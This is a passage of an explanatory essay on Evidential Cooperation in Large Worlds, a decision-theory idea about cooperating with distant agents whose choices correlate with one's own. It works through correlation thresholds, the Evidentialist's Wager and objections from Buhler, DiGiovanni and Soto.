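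This protects ECL for people who hold one of those theories, but not for a strict evidentialist, whose formula makes no distinction between kinds of correlation. Even under those theories, only the part of the agents' resemblance that lies in how they reason about the problem would count. Suppose two distant agents both tend to cooperate because evolution gave each of them a generous temperament. The temperament then plays much the same role as the gene, and the resulting correlation gives neither agent a reason to cooperate.

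Evidentialists reply that they can chew the gum too, an argument known as the tickle defence. The gene presumably makes people chew gum by making them want to. A person who notices whether she has the craving already has the evidence about her genes, and her choice adds nothing to it. If she then turns down the gum because she has read the study and applied EDT, her refusal reflects her reading and not her genes. Oesterheld compares this to wet grass, which is no longer evidence of rain once you know the sprinkler has been on.

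But if her choice is no evidence about her genes once she knows her motives, it might be no evidence about distant agents either. That would answer the gum case objection to EDT but undermine ECL. Wilkinson (2022), in *Can an evidentialist be risk-averse?*, denies that this follows. Other agents resemble us both in their desires and in how they respond to those desires. We can observe a desire before we choose, but we learn how we respond to it only by choosing.

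That seems right for someone who is still undecided. It is less reassuring for someone who knows herself well enough to predict her choice, since she then learns little from making it. The tickle defence therefore does not refute ECL, but it may weaken the correlations ECL relies on.

### Why a causal theorist might bind herself

Causal theorists sometimes cooperate with their copies. In another of Oesterheld's thought experiments, a perfectly trustworthy being called Omega tells you that it will copy you tonight, atom by atom, and that you and your copies will play the donation game tomorrow for a thousand times the usual stakes. With nineteen copies, each player would get $38,000 if all cooperated and $5,000 if all defected. Omega leaves you a book on using self-hypnosis to commit yourself to any action.

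If you follow CDT and care only about your own money, you should read the book. Once the copies exist, nothing you do will affect them, and each of you will defect. But tonight there is only one of you, and any change you make to your mind will affect all twenty decisions tomorrow. Committing yourself to cooperate will therefore get you $33,000 more.

Since a causal theorist can't foresee every such case, she would do better to commit now to doing whatever her present self would have wanted to bind herself to do. Some decision theorists go further and recommend acting on such commitments without ever having made them. Oesterheld thinks the advantage of committing shows that CDT is flawed by its own standard. A causal theorist can reply that it is sometimes worth making yourself irrational. For example, if a bully leaves madmen alone, a sane person may have good reason to take a drug that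 drives her mad, even though madness is still irrational.

The commitment covers only agents whose minds descend from hers after she makes it. It excludes a copy Omega made yesterday and an art lover in another galaxy whose way of reasoning developed without any influence from the suffering reducer. A causal theorist therefore has no reason to bind herself to ECL as a whole.

Everett's view allows a partial exception, because a person can influence her later selves in all her future branches. A causal theorist could bind herself to cooperate with them, including those thirty years from now. There may be vastly many of them, but most will share her values for a long time after the split, so they have little to trade.

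### The Evidentialist's Wager

Someone who finds CDT more convincing may still have doubts about it. MacAskill and colleagues argue that even a small doubt should usually lead an altruist to act as EDT recommends. (Oesterheld and Treutlein are among the paper's five authors, so it isn't an independent endorsement of ECL.)

One example is a moral version of Newcomb's problem. Box A holds one dose of a cure for a fatal disease. Box B holds ten doses if a predictor who is right 99% of the time forecast that you would take only B, and none if she forecast that you would take both. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), taking only B saves 0.99 × 10 = 9.9 lives in expectation and taking both saves 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 11 = 1.1, so taking only B is better by 8.8 lives. Under causal decision theory (CDT), taking both saves exactly one more life than taking only B.

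Now suppose you give EDT a credence of only 1%. One way to hedge is to weight each theory's verdict by your credence in it:

value of A = P(EDT) × EEV(A) + P(CDT) × CEV(A)

EDT then contributes 0.01 × 8.8 = 0.088 in favour of one box, and CDT contributes 0.99 × 1 = 0.99 in favour of two. The total favours taking both boxes, and the stakes under EDT would have to be more than 11.25 times as large to reverse this.

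A large world can make the evidential stakes that much higher. If your taking one box raises by one percentage point the probability that another agent with the same kind of problem does so, that agent adds 0.088 lives to the evidential stakes, and 1,025 such agents bring them to the required level. The causal stakes remain at one life, because you have no effect on the other agents. MacAskill and colleagues quote an estimate that Earth alone could sustain 10^16 future human lives, so they consider about a thousand weakly correlated agents a modest assumption.

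The argument depends on altruism, because an egoist doesn't care how many lives distant agents save. It also depends on hedging between decision theories being rational. In support of hedging, MacAskill and colleagues describe a case in which box A is empty and box B may hold $1 million. A causal theorist is indifferent between taking B alone and taking both, while an evidentialist strongly prefers B alone. A person who is 90% confident in CDT loses nothing by taking B alone if CDT is correct, so it seems clear that she should. But if she ought just to follow the correct theory, and that theory is CDT, she has no reason to prefer either option.

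Hedging between decision theories has problems too. Any rule for weighing the theories is itself open to doubt, so we would need another rule for weighing such rules, and so on without end. For example, nobody can be certain that it is wrong to follow only the theory they find most credible. It is also unclear in what sense we "ought" to hedge, since CDT and EDT already claim to say what is rational. MacAskill and colleagues admit that they haven't solved these problems, and they defend only the claim that if we should hedge, we should generally act as EDT recommends.

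Comparing the stakes requires a common scale. "The Evidentialist's Wager" argues that this is easier here than with rival moral theories, because EDT and CDT are about how to pursue what you value, not what to value. A life saved can therefore count equally under both. This scale doesn't guarantee that EDT will win. Suppose your evil twin faces a Newcomb problem with half your stakes, and gives his winnings to a cause that exactly undoes the good yours does. If you always choose alike, his choice cancels half of what is at stake for you under EDT and none of it under CDT.

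Some agents might tend to choose the opposite of what you choose. If they outnumbered those who choose as you do, EDT would favour taking both boxes. MacAskill and colleagues think this unlikely, because you would have to be unusual among agents for that to be true.

The size of the world creates a more serious difficulty. If there are infinitely many correlated agents, then on some accounts of infinite value the argument works for any credence in EDT above zero. A causal theorist who is 99.9999% sure of her view would then have to act against it for the rest of her life, and she may reasonably take that as evidence against the hedging rule. Someone with a 20% or 30% credence in EDT, which is not unusual given how divided philosophers are, has much less reason to object.

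Even if the Wager succeeds, it doesn't establish ECL. It gives you reason to do what EDT recommends in a large world, but you still have to work out whether EDT recommends cooperation there. Every agent who takes one box in the moral Newcomb problem saves lives, which is what you want, whereas in ECL, cooperation by agents who share your values makes the outcome worse by those values.

### Gambles that many agents take at once

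Accepting EDT has consequences in a large world that are unrelated to trade between values. Wilkinson asks whether an evidentialist can be risk-averse when she helps others. Suppose you can either rescue one person for certain or take a gamble with a 1 in 37 chance of rescuing 38 people and otherwise rescue nobody. The gamble saves slightly more lives on average, about 1.03, but many people would think it better to rescue the one for certain.

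If a million agents face the same decision and all choose as you do, you are in effect choosing for all of them. The safe option saves a million people. If the agents' gambles are independent, the risky option saves about 1,027,000, give or take several thousand, so it is almost certain to save more people. Even a very cautious person should prefer it. Wilkinson argues that with infinitely many correlated agents, an evidentialist must always favour the option with the higher expected moral value, however much she dislikes risk. With finitely many, an extremely risk-averse evidentialist can still favour an option with lower expected moral value.

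Wilkinson assumes that value adds up across the universe, with distant lives counting as much as near ones, and that agents who tend to choose alike outnumber those who tend to choose oppositely. The correlations needn't be perfect, and the outcomes of the gambles may depend on one another as long as the dependence fades with distance. He leaves readers to decide what to conclude, and those who find it absurd to give up the certain rescue can treat the result as an argument against EDT.

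For ECL, the result means that an evidentialist can't refuse to cooperate merely because each distant agent is unlikely to be swayed. Over enough agents, many small, independent chances add up to a nearly certain benefit. But this works only for risks that vary from one agent to the next. A larger population doesn't reduce the risk that EDT is wrong, or that agents with different values don't reason alike about cooperation, because either problem would apply to every agent.

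## How strong must the correlation be?

Under EDT, even a slight resemblance between you and a distant agent can be a reason to cooperate. But cooperating means giving something up, so the correlation must be strong enough, or extend to enough agents, to make up for the loss. Oesterheld calculates the required strength for two agents and argues that in a large world very weak correlations are enough. A larger world helps less than this suggests, because it also contains more agents who share your values, and you lose when they cooperate.

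### Two agents

Suppose that two agents choose at the same time. Each can either keep a benefit worth c to herself or give the other a benefit worth b. Let P(C|C) be the probability that the other agent cooperates given that you do, and P(C|D) the probability that she cooperates given that you defect. Cooperating gets you P(C|C) × b in expectation. Defecting gets you P(C|D) × b, plus the c that you keep. So cooperating is better if

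P(C|C) × b > P(C|D) × b + c.

The correlation, written Δ, is P(C|C) − P(C|D), so the condition becomes

b > c / Δ.

If the two agents always choose alike, Δ is 1, and you should cooperate whenever the other agent gains more from your help than you lose by giving it. If you think she is 80% likely to match your choice, whichever it is, then Δ is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and her gain must be more than 5/3 of your loss. If you think she is 55% likely to match it, Δ is 0.1, and her gain must be more than ten times your loss. Someone who decides by tossing a coin matches you half the time, so Δ is zero. The suffering reducer and the art lover could each give the other 100 while losing 1, so a Δ just above 0.01 would be enough for them.

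The same amount of help benefits you more when it goes to an agent whose choices are more strongly correlated with yours. Oesterheld leaves open whether this still holds when many agents help one another in more complicated patterns. If it does, cooperators might cluster by how strongly they are correlated.

The condition depends on Δ but not on the other agent's overall chance of cooperating, because defecting gains you the same c whatever she does. This isn't true of the payoffs Hofstadter offered his friends, where defecting gained a player $2 against a cooperator ($5 instead of $3) but only $1 against a defector ($1 instead of nothing).

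In the appendix to an essay on one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, Buhler (2022) shows what difference this makes. He uses the probability that the two choices are linked, which plays the same role as Δ. If a lone defector gets $4, the payoffs are additive, and cooperating is better only if that probability is above 1/3. If a lone defector gets $5, the threshold is (Γ + 1)/(Γ + 3), where Γ is the chance that the other player cooperates if the choices are not linked. This threshold ranges from 1/3 to 1/2, so a player must also estimate Γ. The twins in the earlier example needed a 71% chance of matching, which is a Δ of about 0.43.

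Economists and decision theorists call an agent's utility additively separable if it is a sum of separate contributions from each region. This is a more natural assumption for distant agents than for neighbours, because distant agents can't physically interfere with each other's actions. Total utilitarian values are additively separable, but average utilitarian values aren't, because the effect of adding a happy person depends on how happy everyone else is.

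### A billion agents

The same reasoning gives a threshold for the donation game. If you send C, you give up $5 and expect 19Δ more of the other players to cooperate. Each additional cooperator adds $2 to your payoff, so cooperating is better if 38Δ > 5, which means Δ must be above 5/38, or about 0.13. With 2,000 other players, Δ would only have to be above 0.00125, and with a billion, above 2.5 billionths.

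One worry is that distant agents are too unlike us. Oesterheld grants, for the sake of argument, that 99.99% of agents have no correlation with us on this question, perhaps because most have never heard of it. If a billion agents remain, and our cooperating makes each of them one percentage point more likely to cooperate, we can expect 10 million more cooperators. Many of the uncorrelated agents will benefit from our help without giving any, but he doesn't think this matters, since we still gain from the others.

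Multiplying a small probability by a huge number may look like Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger demands your wallet and promises a huge reward in return. However little you believe him, he can promise enough that handing over the wallet has the higher expected value. Oesterheld replies that the mugging will almost certainly get you nothing, whereas many small, separate chances almost certainly add up to something. He compares this to a box of a million balls, each with an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of being blue. You can't tell whether the next ball will be blue, but you can be confident that the box contains about a thousand blue balls.

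The reply depends on the chances being mostly independent. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds*, Nguyen and Aldred's collection of replies to common objections, describes the case in which it would fail. Suppose you have 1% credence that all billion agents decide as you do and 99% credence that none do. You should still expect 10 million more cooperators on average, but you will probably get none. Nguyen and Aldred think only someone very confident in CDT would see her influence this way.

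That seems too quick, because an evidentialist can also doubt that agents with other values reason about cooperation as we do, and this doubt applies to all of them at once. Even so, a 1% chance is much larger than the tiny probabilities that make the mugging absurd, and anyone who maximises expected value should still take it.

### Agents who share your values

The argument from numbers leaves out the loss you can expect when agents who share your values cooperate too. To include it, suppose there are two value systems, each indifferent to what the other aims at. Every agent can either add c to her own values or add b to the other values. Apart from you, n_s agents share your values, and your correlation with each is Δ_s. The other value system has n_o agents, and your correlation with each is Δ_o.

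If you cooperate, you can expect n_o Δ_o more agents of the other kind to cooperate, each of whom adds b to your values. You give up c yourself, and you can expect n_s Δ_s more of the agents who share your values to give up c as well. Cooperating is better if

n_o × Δ_o × b > (1 + n_s × Δ_s) × c.

With one agent of the other kind and nobody else who shares your values, this is the two-agent condition again. In a large world, n_s Δ_s is usually so big that the 1, which stands for your own sacrifice, makes almost no difference. The condition is then

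b / c > (n_s × Δ_s) / (n_o × Δ_o).

The right-hand side stays the same if you make both groups a million times larger or halve both correlations. Once the world is large enough for your own sacrifice to be negligible, making it larger doesn't matter.

Suppose there are a billion agents in each group, with Δ_s at 0.1 and Δ_o at 0.001. If you cooperate, you can expect a million more agents with other values to help you, but you should also expect 100 million more agents who share your values to stop working for those values. You come out ahead only if you gain more than 100 times as much from each agent who helps you as you lose from each agent who stops. The suffering reducer, with her gain of 100 and loss of 1, needed a Δ of only about 0.01 when she and the art lover were the only two agents, but here she would only break even.

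The table shows how the required ratio depends on the correlations and the relative size of the groups.

| Agents with other values for each one who shares yours | Δ_s | Δ_o | Benefit must exceed cost by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 100 |
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.00001 | 100 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 10 |

In the last row, you share the majority's values. Although you are equally correlated with both groups, you need a larger benefit to justify cooperating, because ten agents make the sacrifice for each one who might reciprocate.

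This condition is similar to, but simpler than, an inequality in Treutlein's game-theoretic model. He sorts agents into types by their values and circumstances. A compromise benefits your type if you expect to gain at least as much from other types' compromising as you expect to lose from your own type's compromising. He weights the gains by the probability you assign to another agent belonging to each of the other types, and the loss by the probability you assign to her belonging to yours. If you were certain that everyone was of your type, there could be no trade. His inequality has no separate term for correlation, but he argues that the same probabilities can include doubts about whether others reason similarly enough.

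Treutlein assumes that utilities are additively separable, that an agent's beliefs, utilities and strategy depend only on her type, and that there are very many agents. The simpler condition also assumes that there are only two value systems, that b and c are the same for everyone, that each group has a single correlation, and that cooperating does nothing for one's own values. The last assumption is often too pessimistic, because a compromise can partly serve both sides. Agents then give up less by cooperating, which makes cooperation easier to justify.

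### How much priority your own values keep

With many value systems, an agent may not know which to help, so she might spread her help over all of them. In *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs*, Nguyen, Aldred and Wasil model this with a million agents, of whom 10,000, including you, share your values. Each agent can either take $1 for her own values or have $3 divided equally among the values of all million agents. Your choice makes each agent who shares your values 0.2 percentage points more likely to choose the same way, and each of the others 0.1 points more likely.

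Defecting then brings your values about $21: your own dollar, and $20 from the agents with your values whom you can expect to defect too. Cooperating brings them about $30. Of this, 3 cents comes from your own $3, about 60 cents from agents who share your values, and the remaining $29.70 from agents with other values.

So cooperating is better, but not by much. It stops being better once your influence on those who share your values is about three times your influence on the others. The threshold is about three because cooperating triples the money. If your influence on those who share your values were twenty times your influence on the others, at 2 percentage points instead of 0.2, defecting would be worth about $201 and cooperating about $36. The relative size of the groups hardly matters, unlike in the model with two value systems. If there are more agents with other values, more of them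 can help you, but each divides her help among more recipients.

Oesterheld calculates what happens in the ideal case, where every agent's choice is perfectly correlated with every other's. There are n agents, all with different values and indifferent to one another's. Each can either add c to her own values or add b to the values of each of k agents picked at random. If you take the first option, so does everyone else, and you get c. If you take the second, so does everyone else, and each of the n agents has a k/n chance of including you among those she helps. You can therefore expect

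n × (k/n) × b = k × b.

You should help the others if k × b > c. If k is 1, your own values have no priority over anybody else's, so you should help a stranger whenever you can do more for her values than for your own. It doesn't matter how many uncorrelated agents will defect, whereas in ordinary cooperation people usually try to make sure that those they help will help them in return.

Perfect correlation is a very strong assumption, but your own values can lose their priority without it. If many agents share your values, it is enough for your correlation with the other agents to be as strong as your correlation with them. Finnveden, in *How ECL changes the value of interventions that broadly benefit distant civilizations*, gives a formula that covers the cases in between. He compares helping your own values with helping the values of a civilisation picked at random. One unit of help to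 the random civilisation is worth

f + (1 − f) × r

units of help to your own values. Here f is how much your values overlap with the average civilisation's, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for complete overlap. The ratio r is your average correlation with civilisations that don't share your values, divided by your average correlation with those that do. (He counts partly overlapping values in proportion.)

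If r is 1, the expression equals 1, and you should care as much about the random civilisation's values as about your own. If r is 0, it equals f, which is how much you cared about the random civilisation before considering ECL. Finnveden guesses that f is about 0.18 and r about 1/3. Helping a random civilisation would then be worth about 0.45 as much as helping your own values, or two and a half times as much as without ECL. He calls these numbers wild guesses and says he feels clueless about r in particular.

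Others disagree about r, and some doubt that anyone can estimate it. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, thinks it plausible that we are much more strongly correlated with agents who share our values than with agents who don't. Buhler (2023), in *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio*, doubts that we can reliably estimate how many correlated agents share our values and how many don't.

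### Could the correlation be negative?

The correlations considered so far have all been zero or positive. If some agents tend to do the opposite of what you do, your cooperating is evidence that they will defect, which is a further reason not to cooperate. If Δ_o were negative, no benefit would be large enough to make cooperation worthwhile.

Oesterheld thinks negative correlations are rare. If you believe that about 0.1% of the evolved agents who have thought about ECL cooperate, and you then learn that a randomly chosen one does, you would probably raise your estimate a little. If her choice were negatively correlated with the others', you would have to lower it. He sees no reason why evolution would favour minds that reason as we do and then reverse the conclusion, though a few may exist.

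An agent might also try to become negatively correlated on purpose, so that when she defects, others cooperate. She would have to find out what they were going to do and do the opposite, so she would have to cooperate whenever they defected. She can't adopt that rule and then defect regardless, since someone who always defects isn't correlated with anybody. Oesterheld compares this to resolving to write down the 100th digit of π and then writing 6, hoping to make that digit a 6.

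She would also gain nothing by trying to change herself. If her choices are already uncorrelated with other agents' choices, she can just defect. If they are positively correlated, her decision to change herself is evidence that others will do the same, so she should expect more defection than if she had cooperated.

There is also a mathematical limit on how much negative correlation a group can contain. When there are only two options, three people can all agree, but they can't all disagree with one another. If Alice always does the opposite of Bob, and Bob always does the opposite of Carol, then Alice always does the same as Carol.

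Oesterheld expresses the limit in terms of covariance, a measure of how two quantities vary together, because covariances can be added up. Let each of n agents' choices be 1 if she cooperates and 0 if she defects. The total number of cooperators is the sum of these, and its variance is the sum of the n individual variances plus the covariances of all n(n − 1) ordered pairs of different agents. A variance can't be negative, and the variance of a quantity that is either 0 or 1 is at most 1/4. The covariances must therefore add up to at least −n/4. Dividing by the number of pairs gives

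average covariance ≥ −1 / (4(n − 1)).

The highest possible average is 1/4, which a group reaches if its members always make the same choice and are equally likely to cooperate or defect. As n grows, the lower limit approaches zero, while the upper limit stays at 1/4.

Suppose every agent has the same overall probability of cooperating, p. Then Δ is the covariance divided by p(1 − p), and the same reasoning shows that its average can't be below −1/(n − 1). Since there are n − 1 other agents, an average agent who cooperates can expect at most one fewer cooperator among them than if she defected, however large the group. In the donation game, that would cost her $2 on top of the $5 she gives up. With positive correlations, she could expect up to n − 1 more cooperators.

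Oesterheld suggests that we have reason to act as though positive correlations predominate, because our choice matters far more if they do. He adds that the argument depends on how probable we consider different patterns of correlation, and may not work at all. It would also fail if we were unusual, since a single contrarian can be negatively correlated with everyone else without lowering the average correlation much.

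The limit is also less reassuring for ECL than for the donation game, because it averages over all pairs of agents, and ECL depends on pairs whose values differ. For example, there could be two equally large groups with different values, where everyone within a group makes the same choice and the other group always makes the opposite one. If each group is equally likely to be the one that cooperates, the average covariance is as low as the limit allows, and it is very close to zero when the groups are large. But if you cooperated, everyone who shared your values would make the same sacrifice, and nobody in the other group would help you in return. So the limit doesn't rule out the pattern that would do ECL the most harm. A better reason to dismiss this pattern is that no obvious mechanism would make agents with different values reach opposite conclusions about the same dilemma. It is much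 easier to see how their conclusions might be unrelated, in which case Δ_o would be close to zero.

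## Do our choices correlate with those of agents who have other values?

Whether an agent cooperates depends partly on how she reasons and partly on her values. If reasoning matters most, agents with very different values should tend to make the same choice. Your correlation with agents who have other values, Δ_o, could then be nearly as high as your correlation with those who share yours, Δ_s. If values matter most, Δ_o could be so much lower than Δ_s that hardly any opportunity to cooperate would be worth taking.

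### One procedure, many goals

Suppose two copies of a route planner are guiding cars, one to the coast and the other to the mountains. Each has to choose between a fast toll road and a slow free one. If you learn that the first copy chose the toll road, you should expect the second to do the same, because both use the same code to weigh time against money. The destination is an input to the program, but it doesn't change how the program compares roads.

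Oesterheld argues that agents with different values can still make correlated choices, because instrumental rationality, or skill at achieving one's goals, is independent of what those goals are. Someone who wants to reduce suffering and an art lover could therefore consider the same arguments about copies, dominance and evidence and reach the same conclusion. He makes this claim only about the decision whether to cooperate, so the two agents needn't be alike in other ways. He also points out that the players in the donation game have different goals, since each wants money in a different bank account, yet they can still reason alike.

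The comparison with the donation game makes the case for correlation look easier than it is. The players' goals differ only in whose account counts, so swapping two players' names leaves their problems the same. A suffering reducer and an art lover may also differ in how much they gain from a compromise, in their opportunities to help, and in habits of thought that go with their values.

Moral realists believe that some moral facts don't depend on what anyone thinks, and some of them expect every sufficiently rational agent to discover these facts and act on them. If they are right, the agents who reason well enough to accept ECL might all end up with the same values. Oesterheld grants that these agents would then have no need to cooperate, except to coordinate their efforts.

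He replies that being good at pursuing goals doesn't determine which goals to have. EDT and its rivals tell an agent how to pursue what she values, so she can master all of them without getting closer to the moral truth. The realist must further claim that the kind of thinking that leads someone to cooperate with distant strangers also leads her to the right values. That is hard to reconcile with experience, because people who agree about decision theory often disagree about ethics. An agent can also cooperate without having found the correct decision theory, since several rival theories support cooperation.

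Even if the realist is right, ECL does little harm. If all cooperators had the same values, their compromise would just be those values, and nobody would lose anything by maximising it. A cooperator would lose out only if she didn't realise that the others shared her values, and gave up some of her own aims to promote values that none of them held.

### Do shared values come with shared reasoning?

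Jim Buhler accepts that everyone should take part in ECL in theory. But he doubts that the agents whose choices correlate with ours are typical of cooperators in general. He calls two agents "decision-entangled" if one's decision is evidence about the other's. In *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio*, he argues as follows:

1. Two agents are entangled only if they accept compatible decision theories, process information in similar ways, and have encountered compatible evidence. Otherwise they may come to different beliefs about whether they are entangled at all.
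2. Agents with different values can easily share a decision theory, but that is not enough to meet the other conditions, which are very demanding.
3. Agents who resemble each other because they have a common origin are much more likely to meet all the conditions than agents who became similar independently.
4. The factors that make agents entangled are therefore related to the factors that give them their values.
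5. So the agents entangled with you either roughly share your values or have values that you can hardly predict.

To show how demanding the conditions are, Buhler describes Alice, who wants to spend her career reducing extreme suffering and comes across a talk about ECL. Her reaction to any new argument might depend on her mood, or on the speaker's status and voice. If two versions of Alice heard the same argument on different days, their conclusions might not be entangled. The survey of philosophers gives this some support, since people who have studied the same arguments about Newcomb's problem still disagree.

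However, fragile entanglement alone isn't a problem for ECL. If moods and accidents can weaken Alice's correlation with the person she was last week, they also weaken her correlation with most other agents who share her values. Both Δ_s and Δ_o fall, and in a large world only their ratio matters. Buhler's argument depends much more on his claim about common origins, because that claim implies that accidents weaken her correlation with agents who have other values more than her correlation with those who share hers.

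He supports this claim with an analogy to animals. Two animals that look and behave exactly alike usually inherited their shared traits from a common ancestor. But animals often evolve the same solution separately when a problem has few good ones, as birds and bats did with wings. The decision whether to cooperate has two possible answers and a fairly short list of arguments on each side, so two agents could agree about it without being alike in most other ways.

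Buhler also assumes, for simplicity, that two agents are either entangled or not. This makes partial resemblance look worthless, when even a weak correlation could be enough for cooperation. He wrote the essay in June 2023 and said when he published it that it might no longer reflect his views and that DiGiovanni had made the same case better.

DiGiovanni, a researcher at CLR, doubts that ECL can guide the actions of humans and early AI systems, and probably those of advanced superintelligences too. He sketches a model of decision-making in which agents plausibly correlate much more with those who share their values than with those who don't. CLR lists his essay under December 2025, but it is older, since Buhler cites it with the dates 2023 and 2024. DiGiovanni later wrote that he thought the essay basically held up, although he considered other topics more important.

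One reason to expect this pattern is that agents normally choose by asking what would best serve their own values. A suffering reducer asks whether cooperating would reduce suffering overall. She has to estimate how much suffering distant art lovers could relieve and how much of her own work she would have to give up. Other suffering reducers ask the same question and make similar estimates, so her answer is good evidence about theirs. An art lover asks a different question, which requires different estimates. Even if the two agents reason in exactly the same way, one may find cooperation worthwhile when the other doesn't.

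How much this matters depends on how confident you are that values play such a large part. Suppose you give a probability of s to the hypothesis that a general way of reasoning about dilemmas settles these decisions, whatever the agent's values. You give the remaining 1 − s to the hypothesis that each value system has its own way of settling them, so that your choice tells you nothing about agents with other values. Moods and accidents reduce the correlation between agents who decide in the same way to k. If cooperation is equally likely on both hypotheses, then

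Δ_s = k and Δ_o = s × k.

The ratio of Δ_s to Δ_o is 1/s, so k makes no difference. With two equally large groups, cooperating is better if

s > c / b,

where c is what an agent gives up by cooperating and b is what the other side gains. If c is 1 and b is 100, as in the example of the suffering reducer, you should cooperate unless you are more than 99% confident that each value system has its own way of deciding. If b is only 3, a confidence of 67% is enough to make defecting better.

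Sceptics need to be nearly certain that general reasoning has almost no influence on the decision, not just that values have some, or else they have to argue that the gains are small. Supporters need to think it reasonably likely, not just possible, that the decision to cooperate comes from a way of reasoning shared by agents who want different things. The model also assumes that you know what the other agents want, which Buhler considers the most doubtful requirement of all.

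### What counts as the same choice?

Suppose two route planners agree about toll roads. If one turns left at a junction, you still learn nothing about which way the other will turn. So whether their choices correlate depends on whether you describe those choices as decisions about toll roads or as turns at junctions. The same problem arises with distant agents, because their options may be nothing like ours.

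Nguyen and Aldred discuss this objection in *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds*. Suppose a distant agent can keep $1 or give it up so that you receive $10, while you can send her any amount you like. It isn't obvious which amount would be equivalent to her generous option, so you don't know how much you would have to send to make it more likely that she gives up her dollar. You may also disagree about what counts as doing nothing. If she has a third option, to keep her dollar and also give you one at no cost to herself, you might see that as the default, while she sees it as a favour.

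Nguyen and Aldred know of unpublished work arguing that this problem is serious enough to make ECL irrelevant. They disagree, because they think agents with different options could still face the same choice at a more abstract level. Each agent could decide whether to commit to doing her best, from now on, for the combined values of all the agents she cooperates with. Nguyen and Aldred are optimistic that this commitment is possible, that it would occur naturally to many different agents, and that these agents would be in similar situations when deciding whether to make it.

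Finnveden's *Asymmetric ECL* proposes a procedure that agents in different positions could share. Each agent considers everyone else who is deciding what to do, and looks for a joint policy that recommends an action to each of them. She should expect following the policy to serve her own values better than simply pursuing them would. If she does her part, that is evidence that the others are doing theirs, even if their actions look completely different from hers.

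A reader who commented on Nguyen and Aldred's article called their assumptions a huge crux and doubted that humans can commit to maximising the combined values. Intending to help other values doesn't ensure that your future self will do so. Suppose the commenter later gets the chance to do something much better for a broad range of values than for his own. If he takes it, that is evidence about what similar agents do in that specific situation. But because he knows he is deciding on the spot rather than automatically maximising the combined values, his choice tells him little about whether he or anyone else really made the general commitment.

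He could try to change himself in cruder ways, such as spending time among people with different values. But the more specific the step, the fewer agents face the same decision. He would also be wary of irreversibly changing his values on the basis of a complicated argument that he might later reject.

His objection is a good reason to doubt that a human can cooperate once and for all by making a resolution, but it's less convincing about the individual choices that come later. An agent who helps others because she gives up little and they gain a lot is acting on a reason that could apply in many otherwise different situations. For supporters, what matters is that the agents respond to the same reason. A sceptic who denies that their choices correlate would have to hold that the details of each situation affect the decision so much that the shared reason has very little influence.

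Nguyen and Aldred admit that correlations might be limited in other ways. Agents might fall into several clusters according to how they make decisions, with correlations only inside each cluster. Some agents, such as a distant superintelligence, might also already know what we do, in which case their own choices would give them no further evidence about ours.

Still, they suggest that even a narrow group of partners might have values roughly typical of evolved civilisations. Buhler thinks this would be incredibly surprising. An agent who doesn't share Alice's values must have become entangled with her by one of a few narrow paths, and he sees no reason why agents with all kinds of values would be equally likely to take them.

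### When agents disagree about how similar they are

Buhler assumes that there is an objective fact about whether two agents are entangled. Martín Soto argues that such correlations depend on the reasoner's own beliefs, and that different reasoners may never come to agree about them through experience.

Soto imagines two programs, Alice and Bob, that can read each other's code but can't work out in advance what the other will do. To decide whether to cooperate, Alice estimates how likely Bob is to cooperate if she does and if she doesn't. The correlation Δ is the difference between these two estimates. After choosing, Alice can check the estimate for her actual choice against what Bob does. She can never check the other estimate, because her code was never going to make that choice, so she can't check Δ either.

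If Alice makes bad predictions about ordinary mathematics, she will eventually find out and improve her methods. But she gets no such feedback on her estimates about choices she doesn't make. Two agents could therefore become equally good at mathematics while continuing to disagree about how their choices are related. For example, suppose Alice considers a commitment that would help her and Bob cooperate, but decides against it because she predicts that Bob would respond badly. Bob would have responded well, and is surprised that she doesn't make the commitment. Both end up worse off, and neither learns which prediction was wrong.

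The same kind of disagreement could arise between the suffering reducer and the art lover. Each can give the other 100 by giving up 1, so each should cooperate if she thinks Δ is above 0.01. Suppose the suffering reducer estimates it at 0.05 and the art lover at 0.005. The suffering reducer expects to gain 5 by cooperating, so she cooperates. The art lover expects to gain only 0.5, so she defects. The suffering reducer ends up with nothing and the art lover with 101. They live too far apart to observe each other, so neither will learn what the other did.

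If the suffering reducer had known that art lovers tend to make low estimates of similarity, she would have had reason to lower her own. Disagreement between two agents about how similar they are is evidence that they don't reason alike. So an agent deciding whether to cooperate has to consider how similar the others think they are to her, as well as how similar they seem to her.

Cooperation doesn't always require the correlation to be symmetric, though. Nguyen and Aldred consider a case in which Alice's choice is evidence about Bob's, Bob's is evidence about Charlie's, and Charlie's is evidence about Alice's, but not the other way round. They think Alice should help Charlie. If each agent helps the one whose choice is evidence about her own, then Alice helps Charlie, Charlie helps Bob, and Bob helps Alice. By helping Charlie, Alice gets evidence that Bob is following the same policy and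 helping her.

Soto is mildly optimistic about superintelligences because he thinks the most effective methods of predicting mathematics may be similar enough for distant ones to agree on the correlations that matter. He puts the chance that disagreement about these correlations prevents them from coordinating at about 20%, assuming that coordinating is all they are trying to do. This is less reassuring for humans, who have had little practice at predicting minds very different from their own. One remedy Soto considers, cooperating occasionally to see how others respond, won't help in ECL because we never see the response.

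Soto's argument also weakens confident scepticism. If Δ_o is a matter of reasonable belief, then the butterfly effects Buhler describes don't make it zero. Alice can't predict how her mood or the speaker's voice will affect her, so her choice can still be some evidence about the choice of an agent in slightly different circumstances. Buhler thinks everyone should assume that ECL makes no practical difference until there is solid evidence that it does. But he expects never to get such evidence, so its absence may be only weak evidence that ECL makes no difference.

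### What experiments can show

In Shafir and Tversky's experiments, players cooperated more often when they didn't know the other player's choice than when they knew the other player had cooperated or knew the other player had defected. If they had reasoned consistently and ignored what their own choice indicated about the other player's, their cooperation rate when they didn't know should have been between the rates in the other two cases. It was 21 percentage points above the higher one.

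This gap could have explanations other than superrationality and poor reasoning. Some players may cooperate because they hope the other player will too, and lose interest in cooperating once they learn what she did. The experiments are therefore weak evidence that people reason superrationally.

Testing whether superrationality is correct would be even harder. An experiment might show that people who cooperate with similar partners earn more on average than people who defect. Causal theorists already expect this, but deny that it is a reason to cooperate. Telling the players about earlier results would also change the problem, because they would learn less from their own decisions.

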